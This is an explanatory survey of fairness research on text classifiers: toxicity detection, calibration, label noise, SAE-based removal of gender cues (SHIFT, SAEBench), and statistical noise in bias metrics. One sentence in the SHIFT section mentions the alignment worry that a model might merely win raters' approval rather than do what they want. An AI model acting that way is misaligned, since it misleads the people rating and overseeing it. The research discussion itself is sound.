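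Another of their experiments suggests that worst-group accuracy can rise without the classifier getting better, across the groups, at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The experiment first trained a weak model on the patterns alone, then trained the main classifier to rely less on whatever the weak model could already predict. Finding the patterns with UNMASK, rather than in simpler ways, made the classifier more accurate on all eight groups of harmless comments and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. The method made the groups more equal, raising the lowest accuracy from 59% to 66%, but the plain average of the 16 accuracies was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training.

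### Does robust training make the scores fairer?

Worst-group accuracy is calculated from yes-or-no decisions. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) examined the underlying scores of three DistilBERT classifiers, trained normally, with group balancing and with group DRO. The study used its own split of 200,000 Jigsaw comments, so its results should not be ranked against those above.

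The comparison includes calibration error, which Surana calculated by sorting the comments into 15 bins by score and comparing the average score in each bin with the share of comments in that bin that were toxic. An error of 0.10 means the two differ by ten percentage points on average.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Group balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
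| BPSN AUC, gay or lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, white people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error, no identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Calibration error, white people | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |

Both robust methods raised the BPSN AUC for all eight identities, so harmless comments about these groups outscored toxic background comments less often. Both also lowered the BNSP AUC for every identity with enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments about those groups scored below harmless background comments more often. The subgroup AUC, which compares toxic and harmless comments about the same group, hardly changed. As in the experiment with UNMASK, training moved the groups' scores relative to the background without improving the ranking within each group.

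Group balancing and group DRO both made calibration worse. Group balancing roughly tripled the calibration error for comments about white people. Group DRO made the error similar for every group, mostly by raising it for comments that mention no identity and for seven of the eight identities. The error fell slightly only for comments about Jewish people. A moderator who reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of toxicity would be misled more often after training with either method.

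The results for the smaller groups are uncertain. The test set had only 83 comments about Jewish people, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show some calibration error on so few, because the share of toxic comments in each bin varies by chance. The difference of 0.134 between Jewish people and the background under ordinary training is therefore probably an overestimate. The tripling for white people was measured on 276 comments and is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample.

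Poor calibration also weakens the common safeguard of sending uncertain cases to human moderators. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments about which the ordinary classifier was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Setting aside uncertain comments did not help with group DRO, because the classifier's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. For comments about white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more with all three classifiers, however many uncertain comments Surana removed. The classifiers made many of these mistakes confidently, so moderators who review only uncertain cases would not see them.

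### Is the remaining error bias or label noise?

At 73% worst-group accuracy, a classifier's predictions differ from the labels on more than a quarter of the comments in that group. Some of those labels are wrong or arbitrary, since a single rater's vote often decided them. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that noisier labels for some identities could account for part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. They could not estimate how much because the groups are too small to train a separate classifier for each identity.

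Their group DRO figures show a pattern that both explanations have to account for. The toxic share in the table comes from the group sizes in their test set.

| Identity | Share labelled toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
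| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the classifier flags harmless comments about that identity. We would expect this if the classifier treated "Black" as evidence of toxicity and "Christian" as evidence against it, but it could also happen if comments about race contained more borderline remarks. In that case, even a classifier that ignored identity words would make more mistakes on those comments, and raters would disagree about them more.

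The table also shows the limits of changing the threshold. Flagging comments about Christians more readily would catch more attacks on them with a modest increase in false alarms. For LGBTQ people, accuracy on toxic and harmless comments is already almost equal at about 75%, so raising one by changing the threshold would probably lower the other. Improving both would require better labels or a classifier that better separates toxic from harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

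A hypothetical example shows how far label noise alone could lower the score. Suppose that, of 1,000 comments about one group, 700 would each be called toxic by 5% of people, 150 by 30%, and 150 by 80%. A perfect judge of majority opinion would flag only the last 150. If four people rated each comment and a tie counted as toxic, about 208 comments would be labeled toxic, including about 52 from the 30% set. The perfect judge would agree with 70% of those toxic labels, or 87% if ten people rated each comment.

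The mix of comments in this calculation is invented, so the real ceiling may not be 70%. A classifier could also beat the perfect judge by learning to flag the middle set, which most people consider harmless. It would then match 95% of the toxic labels and 87% of the harmless ones, so its worst-group accuracy would be higher even though it represented public opinion less well.

Label noise can also harm training, because methods such as Just Train Twice and group DRO give extra weight to comments with a high loss, and mislabelled comments tend to have a high loss. Jo and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds by reversing a random 30% of the training labels. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, while POTER, which does not use the loss to choose its weights, fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. A method designed to correct noisy labels failed when the errors were concentrated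 in the small groups, with a worst-group accuracy of 7.5% when 60% of the labels in those groups were wrong.

POTER scored 71.0% on CivilComments, below LEIA and GIC, although one might expect it to lead if noisy training labels were the main obstacle. This is only weak evidence against the noise explanation, because POTER relies on correct validation labels, and the same raters labeled the training and validation comments. No training method can remove errors from the test labels.

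Tests that do not depend on the raters' votes give better evidence of bias. Borkan and colleagues used template sentences whose correct label was obvious, and the classifiers still treated identity terms differently. The UNMASK edits removed identity words from real comments, which lowered the toxicity score but left the correct label unchanged. Neither test measures how much of the missing 27% comes from classifiers responding to identity words, and neither used the best classifiers in the rankings.

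The individual votes that Jigsaw released would allow a more direct test. Researchers could recalculate the accuracies using only comments on which nearly all raters agreed, preferably those with ten or more votes. Accuracy would rise for every group because the hardest comments would be gone, so the useful comparison is between groups. If a classifier still flagged harmless comments about Black people far more often than equally uncontroversial comments about Christians, disagreement among raters could not explain the difference. If the difference disappeared, borderline comments and noisy labels probably caused most of it. Raters can also agree on a mistake, so people from the groups mentioned would need to check the comments on which the result depends.

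## Can interpretability tools remove gender from a classifier that relies on it?

Interpretability tools can remove gender from a classifier in a simple test built from Bias in Bios. Researchers inspected the internal features of a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to occupation, which raised its accuracy from 62% to 88.5%. But deleting pronouns and titles from the training text works about as well, so the result is weak evidence that such tools would remove a subtler or unknown cue.

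Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally. Their findings are hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts a network uses. Bias in Bios makes checking easier because every biography is labeled with both gender and occupation. Researchers can train a classifier to rely on gender, apply a tool for finding and removing unwanted cues, and then measure whether the predictions still depend on gender.

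### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single position in that list, a neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things, so people can rarely say what it represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

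x = f(1)v(1) + f(2)v(2) + … + b + error

Here x is the list of activations, each v is the fixed direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. Training keeps the error small while penalising the total strength of the features:

loss = size of the error + λ × (|f(1)| + |f(2)| + …)

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without concept labels. Researchers hope that allowing only a few features to be active at once will make each one match a concept a person can recognise.

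In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using about two billion tokens of general text. One feature responds to female words in women's biographies and makes the model more likely to predict words like "husband" and "née". Another responds to "RN" and "nurse". Setting the first feature's strength to zero should remove a gender cue and keep the nursing cue.

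### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues tested their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), on an extreme case in which the training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender and occupation therefore predicted the label equally well. The groups can't be balanced because there are no male nurses or female professors to give more weight to, and concept erasure based on the same data would erase occupation along with gender.

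SHIFT has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a biography.
2. Estimate how much switching off each SAE feature would affect the classifier, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most and the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to occupation. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
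4. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data with the features still off.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Marks and colleagues scored each prediction against the person's occupation and against their gender, counting "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignores gender would score 50% on gender.

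| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

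Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns show how accurately the original classifier labeled them. It was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, accuracy was about 95% for the first pair of groups and 91% for the second.

The result after retraining is more impressive because the classifier's reliance on gender fell slightly further, even though using gender would still have helped it fit the biased training data. If SHIFT had left an easily used gender signal in the activations, retraining would probably have brought the bias back.

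The keyword method gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography and 20 words such as "triage" and "tenure". It did fairly well, but someone has to choose the words. Switching off neurons did much worse, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which neurons to switch off. They abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the most influential features in this task an average of 81.5 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

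Marks and colleagues were concerned with a broader problem than gender. When people train a language model by rating its answers, a model that does what they want and one that merely wins their approval can fit the ratings equally well. Telling them apart would require a method that works without examples in which they differ.

### Turning the experiment into a benchmark

Reading dozens of features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried a quicker method, which trains a second classifier to predict gender and switches off the features that influence it most. Because this method needs gender labels, it tests whether an SAE can isolate a known cue, not whether a person can spot an unwanted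 one.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included the quicker method in a suite of eight measures of SAE quality. They call the score spurious correlation removal (SCR):

SCR = (accuracy with features off − accuracy of the biased classifier) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy of the biased classifier)

A score of 1 means switching off the features recovered all the lost accuracy, and 0 means it recovered none. The SHIFT figures above from before retraining would give a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

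SAEBench uses four pairs of occupations from Bias in Bios: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. It also uses four pairs from Amazon reviews, where the classifier should identify the product type and ignore whether the review is positive.

The second score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), doesn't involve gender. It uses a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of five occupations: accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. Write A(j) for the accuracy of the classifier for occupation j, and A(i, j) for its accuracy after switching off the features most relevant to occupation i:

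TPP = average of [A(j) − A(i, j)] where i = j, minus the average of [A(j) − A(i, j)] where i ≠ j

If switching off the features for each occupation lowers the accuracy of that occupation's classifier by 25 points and that of the others by 2 points, the TPP score is 0.23. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite signs, which would give good SAEs negative scores. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which still uses both scores, describes TPP as a difference between drops in accuracy, as in the example above.

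Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model than Pythia-70M, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of generality, did best on both scores. It was worse than some other designs at reconstructing the activations, which is how most earlier research had evaluated SAEs. For most of the other designs, a larger dictionary lowered the SCR score, probably because general features split into narrower ones. If one feature for women becomes separate features for "she", female names and motherhood, switching off a fixed number of features removes less of the gender cue.

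The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M. In the 2024 study, the biased classifiers relied mostly on gender on Pythia-70M but mostly on occupation on Gemma-2-2B, although both cues predicted the training labels perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task for Gemma and removed occupation to improve the prediction of gender. They also chose occupation pairs and training settings for which the classifier used both cues. These choices make sense for comparing SAEs, but the scores do not measure how often a classifier would pick up a gender cue in ordinary use.

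### Are the benchmark scores reliable?

Other researchers soon adopted these tests. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied SAEs specialised for rare concepts to a Pythia-70M classifier for Bias in Bios, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SCR on the biographies to test combinations of SAEs. But David Chanin, one of the creators of SAEBench, now advises against using SCR or TPP at all.

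Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 features turned off, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 features turned off, the scores also fell as the SAEs trained, when they should have risen.

Chanin then created artificial activations from a known set of features, so that each SAE's features could be compared with the true ones. With ten features turned off, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 imperfect ones. With 500 turned off, SCR scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

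The case against SCR is weaker when only a few features are switched off. With ten off, the same correlation was 0.65, although it ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin varied the artificial data. The 2024 study switched off up to 50 features and found that both scores generally rose during training. It used different SAEs, so the two results can both be right. Even so, small differences in SCR or TPP are poor grounds for preferring one SAE to another. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) similarly consider SAE benchmarks based on language models too noisy to detect improvements in design.

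These problems affect the ranking of SAEs, but they don't undermine the SHIFT result, which came from a large change in accuracy on balanced data.

### Deleting the words instead

The more serious objection to SHIFT is that the task may be too easy. The early 2025 Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* compares SHIFT with deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training set. It also separates the 55 features by their location in the model. Ten come from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet used context, so these features can do little more than detect particular words.

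| Change | Occupation accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features off | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Pronouns and titles deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Ten word detectors thus achieved most of the improvement, and deleting the words, which requires no SAE, matched the best SHIFT result. The comparison slightly favors deletion, because the 93.7% comes from a classifier that used an early layer of Pythia-70M. With the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached only 86.5%. Still, the task barely requires a language model, since a classifier trained on the biased data with gendered words removed was right 92.7% of the time using only the token embeddings of another model.

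Deletion works much better for nurses and professors than scrubbing did in the original 28-occupation task, where large gaps remained. Nurses' and professors' biographies use very different vocabularies, so once the pronouns are gone, words like "patient" and "dissertation" are far stronger clues than "husband". Physicians and surgeons would be a harder pair because their vocabularies overlap more. Linear concept erasure also leaves most of the gap in the full task. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), LEACE reduced the TPR gap only from 14.2 to 12.1 points.

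Simpler methods have also outperformed SAEs on other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. Chanin cites studies in which logistic regression detected concepts better than classifiers built on SAE features, and in which prompting a model controlled its behaviour better than adjusting its SAE features.

One reply to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* accepts the comparison but points out that SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas deletion requires knowing the cue in advance. The reply also raises the possibility that SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it might fail wherever deletion fails. Switching off the 45 features outside the embedding layer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because features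 in later layers can also respond to pronouns.

### Carrying gender features over to image generators

Wu and colleagues used the biographies to find gender directions for a different task, generating pictures of people at work. They trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, the part of the image generator that turns a prompt into numbers. For each occupation, they subtracted the average feature strengths for women's biographies from those for men's. When a prompt names the occupation, the method shifts the encoder's activations z along this difference:

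new z = z + D(γ × [men's average − women's average])

D is the part of the SAE that converts features back into activations, and γ is a small negative number. For an occupation outside the 28, the method uses a weighted mixture of the known differences.

For prompts that specify a man or a woman, the share of images showing the wrong gender fell from 0.84% to 0.06% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.78% to 0.60% with version 2.1. With ten images for each gender in each of 83 occupations, that would be a drop from only 14 images to 1 for version 1.4 and from 13 to 10 for version 2.1.

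Prompts that don't specify a gender are a better test of stereotypes. Wu and colleagues measured the share of images showing whichever gender was more common for an occupation, and reported a reduction of over 6% with the newer SDXL model. But the sample was small. With ten images per occupation, even a generator equally likely to show either gender would average about 62% on this measure.

Since γ is negative, every shift is towards the women's average, which should help with surgeons but could make pictures of nurses even more one-sided. The SAE may also contribute little. D is linear, so if the SAE reconstructs activations well, the shift is roughly the difference between the average activations for men's and women's biographies, which anyone could calculate without an SAE.

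### Would it work for an unknown cue?

Gender is an unusually easy cue to find and remove in Bias in Bios because it has two values in the data and pronouns mark it repeatedly in most biographies. A classifier might instead rely on a cue such as modest phrasing or signs of a wealthy upbringing, spread over many features that each look harmless. An SAE might also have no feature for the cue. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used left 1% to 15% of the variation in activations unexplained, and a person reading the features would not see a cue in that remainder.

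Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that doesn't require knowing the unwanted cue in advance, and none of its steps uses gender labels. But they built the training set around gender, so they knew what they were likely to find when they judged the features. Their experiment is therefore a much better test of removing a cue than of discovering one. The UNMASK search on the Jigsaw comments came closer to testing discovery, because it found identity words without using the identity labels. However, those words are easy to see in the text.

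Even after a feature is found, it can be hard to judge whether it is relevant, because some features, like some words, reflect both gender and occupation. The balanced test set shows whether switching off a gender feature helped, but nobody could build such a test set in advance for an unknown cue, so a mistaken judgement could go unnoticed.

A blind test would provide better evidence. One team could train classifiers on data with a hidden cue, and a second team, unaware of the cue, would have to use SAEs to find and remove it. The first team would then test the resulting classifiers on balanced data. To show that SAEs are worth using, the second team would have to do better than a third team that could only read the training texts and delete words.

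## Does a smaller gap on Bias in Bios mean a fairer classifier?

A smaller gap on Bias in Bios is some evidence of a fairer classifier, but the gap can also shrink by chance or because researchers chose a different measure or test set. Even a classifier with no gap can be biased. Setting separate thresholds for women and men can equalise their true positive rates, yet among women in male-dominated occupations the classifier still favours those with typically masculine biographies. Balancing the training data narrows the gap in a classifier's output, but the model's internal representations can still reveal gender. As a result, much of the gap can return when someone reuses the model.

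### One classifier, three test sets

Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies and tested the classifier on three versions of the test set. The original had the same gender balance as the training data. They balanced the other two, one by subsampling and one by oversampling, so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men.

In the table, "correlation" is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women in the training data, and "total" is the sum of the absolute gaps over the 28 occupations.

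| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, total | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gap, total | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |

The TPR results barely changed, but the correlation for precision reversed sign. In occupations with many women, the classifier's labels tended to be more reliable for women on the original test set and more reliable for men on the balanced ones.

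This reversal is a matter of arithmetic. For each gender, precision depends on how many members of the occupation the test set contains:

precision = (TPR × members) / (TPR × members + FPR × others)

Balancing the test set changes how many women and men it contains, but not the classifier's error rates. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 2% of other women and 0.5% of other men as nurses. The invented test set below includes 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not nurses.

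| | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses / male nurses | 90 / 10 | 90 / 90 | 10 / 10 |
| Women labelled "nurse", right / wrong | 81 / 20 | 81 / 20 | 9 / 20 |
| Men labelled "nurse", right / wrong | 8 / 5 | 72 / 5 | 8 / 5 |
| Precision, women | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Precision, men | 62% | 94% | 62% |
| Precision gap | +19 points | −13 points | −31 points |

The classifier labels women "nurse" too readily, making 20 mistakes in every version of the test set. In the original, it also labels 81 women "nurse" correctly, so most of the women it labels "nurse" are nurses. Subsampling leaves only nine of those correct labels, so most are not. Oversampling also reverses the gap, but it does so by repeating male nurses, which adds 64 correct labels for men and no new mistakes.

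The earlier study by Orgad and colleagues also used RoBERTa and a subsampled test set, but it reports a positive correlation of 0.40 for precision rather than this reversal. Its precision gaps add up to only 0.015 over all 28 occupations, or about 0.05 percentage points each, which is implausibly small. The study probably calculated precision differently, so the later figures are more credible.

### Should researchers balance the test set?

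Orgad and Belinkov recommend balancing the test set because they think data for measuring bias should be as unbiased as possible. The precision gap supports their view. If the invented classifier had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% for both genders, its precision on the original test set would be 89% for women and 47% for men. The whole difference would come from the shortage of male nurses and would disappear on a balanced test set.

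The argument against balancing the test set is that precision on the original set is useful in practice. A recruiter who searches for nurses wants to know what share of the people returned are nurses. Most nurses are women, so a balanced test set doesn't represent the population the recruiter is searching.

Balancing the test set also has little effect on the TPR gap, which doesn't depend on how many women and men the set contains, and can make the estimate less precise. Subsampling would leave about 35 male rappers, instead of more than 300, to compare with the roughly 35 female ones. Oversampling would repeat each female rapper about nine times, which adds no information but can make the margin of error look smaller than it is.

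Balancing the test set by oversampling or subsampling can move a measure in opposite directions. Sufficiency compares the true occupations of women and men to whom the classifier gave the same label. The total difference was 1.94 on the original test set, 0.74 after oversampling and 9.15 after subsampling. It seems best to use the original test set for the TPR gap, and to report precision on both the original and balanced test sets, stating how the latter were balanced.

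The choice of measure can also determine whether a debiasing method seems to work. When Orgad and colleagues oversampled the training data, the total TPR gap fell by 10%, but the total gap in false positive rates rose by 13%. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on gender bias and found that about a third reported no measure of a model's behaviour on an actual task. All but two of the rest reported at most three, typically without explaining the choice. Orgad and Belinkov advise researchers to report many measures or to justify the one they choose by the harm it captures.

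### How much of a gap is chance?

A test set gives only an estimate of the TPR gap, and for rare groups the estimate is poor. Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of rappers of either gender. With 35 women and 316 men in the test set, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 35 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 316) = 0.087

The margin of error is about twice that, or 17 percentage points, so a measured gap of −10 points is compatible with a true gap anywhere from −27 to +7 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 female rappers, even if the rate for men were known exactly, but the whole dataset contains fewer than 150.

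Estimates for common occupations are much more precise. The original bag-of-words classifier's recognition rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for female surgeons than for male surgeons. With about 500 women and 2,900 men, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, proposes a more cautious calculation based on Bernstein's inequality. With n examples, the probability that the measured gap differs from the true one by more than t is at most:

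2 × exp( −n × t² / [2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)] )

Here σ² is the variance of the examples' individual contributions to the gap, C is the maximum penalty for a mistake, and γ is the smaller group's minimum share of the population. Ethayarajh applied the formula to WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that tests whether a program relies on gender stereotypes about occupations when it decides whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose a program is 5 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on the others. Researchers would need 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as WinoBias has, to conclude with 95% confidence that the program is biased.

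That requirement is probably too strict. It assumes the largest possible variance, while an ordinary margin-of-error calculation would require at most about 1,500 sentences. In Ethayarajh's experiment on other data, intervals designed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time contained it every time. But Ethayarajh is right that, whatever the method of calculation, measuring no gap does not show that there is no bias. For rappers, a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 17 points in either direction.

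### Why noise inflates the RMS gap

Chance errors in the 28 gaps do not cancel out in the RMS gap, because squaring makes them all positive. Suppose no occupation has a true gap and every measured gap has a standard error of 0.05. The expected square of each measured gap is 0.05², or 0.0025, so the average of the 28 squares is also about 0.0025. Its square root is 0.05. A classifier with no true gap in any occupation would therefore get an RMS gap of about 0.05. More generally:

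measured RMS² ≈ true RMS² + average squared standard error

Noise therefore inflates small gaps much more than large ones. With the same standard errors, a measured RMS gap of 0.111 corresponds to a true gap of about 0.10, while a measured gap of 0.06 corresponds to a true gap of about 0.03.

A classifier that correctly labels about 70% of people in every group would still show an RMS gap of roughly 0.04 on the full test set by chance alone, given the sizes of the occupations and their gender balances. On a test set a tenth of the size, the gap would be about 0.12. The 0.035 that the reductions method achieved in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues could therefore be mostly noise.

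Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same inflation in six summary measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, such as the difference between the highest and lowest group performance. They correct the variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error and setting negative results to zero. They did not study the RMS gap, but the same subtraction works for it if done before taking the square root.

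Lum and colleagues also warn against the bootstrap, a common way to calculate margins of error. It draws many random samples from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the measure for each one. This resampling adds more noise to what is already in the test set. In the example with no true gaps, the bootstrap samples would give RMS gaps of around 0.07. When they simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero, even with the simple correction. After they subtracted both sources of noise, more than 99% of the intervals contained zero.

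The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

The main finding on Bias in Bios can't be noise, because random errors would not track each occupation's share of women so closely. Small differences between debiasing methods may still be noise, especially since training adds its own variation. In the study by Orgad and colleagues, the untreated classifier's total TPR gap averaged 2.39 over ten runs with different random seeds, and typically varied by 0.26 from run to run. Oversampling lowered the average by 0.25, so a researcher who trained each version only once could easily have seen no improvement.

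### Which women does the classifier miss?

The TPR gap compares women as a group with men as a group, so it can't show whether a classifier treats some women worse than others. Cheng and colleagues found that, among women in the same occupation, classifiers favoured more masculine biographies in male-dominated occupations and more feminine ones in female-dominated occupations. They call this social norm bias. To measure this, they use a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that a biography is a woman's as its femininity score. For each occupation, they calculate the rank correlation between the women's femininity scores and the probabilities that the occupation classifier gives to the true occupation. They then correlate these 28 results with the occupations' shares of women.

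Here is an invented example with four female surgeons.

| | Femininity score | Probability of "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Beth | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Carol | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Diana | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The rank correlation is −0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier recognises Anna and Carol, so its TPR for women is 50%. If its TPR for men is 75%, lowering the women's threshold to 0.4 adds Beth and closes the gap. But the classifier still misses Diana, who has the most feminine biography. The correlation also stays at −0.8, because changing the threshold does not change the order of the probabilities.

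The same thing happened with the real biographies. The table shows the results for the classifier that uses averaged word embeddings. For the last column, Cheng and colleagues calculated femininity only from words irrelevant to the occupation.

| Debiasing method | RMS gap | Correlation with gender norms | Using irrelevant words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each gender | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
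| Separate classifier for each gender | 0.060 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reweighting | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Reductions | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Separate thresholds brought the RMS gap to zero but left the correlation with gender norms at 0.85, the same as without debiasing. Adversarial training had the largest RMS gap and the weakest correlation. Reductions did fairly well on both measures, so reducing the gap does not necessarily conflict with weakening the correlation, but achieving one does not guarantee the other.

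The RMS gap of exactly zero is suspicious. Even if the thresholds had removed every true gap, chance should have produced a measured gap of a few points on new biographies. The researchers probably set the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the gap, so an employer who copied the method should expect a gap above zero.

The correlation based on irrelevant words alone remained clearly above zero with separate thresholds. It was too low to distinguish from zero, given only 28 occupations, with reweighting, reductions and adversarial training. For BERT, it was close to zero with all three methods tested.

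The femininity score seems to reflect norms outside the dataset. Cheng and colleagues compared their scorer's word weights with the ratings that students at US universities had given 600 words, from most feminine to most masculine, and found a correlation of 0.68.

Cheng and colleagues describe their method as a way to diagnose possible harm, not as a definitive measure. Another equally accurate scorer could rank the same women differently. Text also captures only part of how people express gender, and removing social norm bias would not remove other kinds of bias. The final correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A correlation of 0.85 indicates a consistent pattern across occupations, but not how many women the classifier misses because of it.

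### Gender inside the model

A classifier's outputs can become fairer even when its internal representation still reveals gender. Orgad and colleagues measured how easily a second, linear classifier could predict gender from that representation. The linear classifier trains on a small part of the biographies, predicts gender for the next part, adds that part to its training data, and repeats this through the whole set. Better predictions reduce the number of bits needed to record everyone's gender. Compression is the number of bits needed without these predictions divided by the number needed with them, so a higher value means that gender is easier to predict from the representation.

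Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the original biographies lowered its compression from 10.1 to 4.1, so learning to recognise occupations made gender harder to extract. Orgad and colleagues then froze each fine-tuned model and retrained only its last layer on the original, unbalanced data. The table shows the average TPR gap per occupation and the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation, before and after this retraining.

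| Data for fine-tuning | Compression | Average gap, before | Average gap, after | Correlation, before | Correlation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 8.5 points | 8.9 points | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 7.7 points | 9.3 points | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling did not significantly reduce compression, which is consistent with it losing most of its benefit after retraining. Oversampling made gender easier to extract, and the retrained classifier had larger gaps than the one never trained on balanced data. Scrubbing had the lowest compression, and its gaps hardly changed.

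Orgad and colleagues call debiasing superficial when the outputs improve but gender remains easy to read from the model's representation. An employer who used the subsampled classifier without retraining it would still have benefited from the smaller gaps. When the researchers froze RoBERTa before any fine-tuning, subsampled data lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16, although the representation was exactly the same. The risk arises when someone takes a supposedly debiased model and trains it for another task, because retraining on unbalanced data teaches the last layer to rely on gender again.

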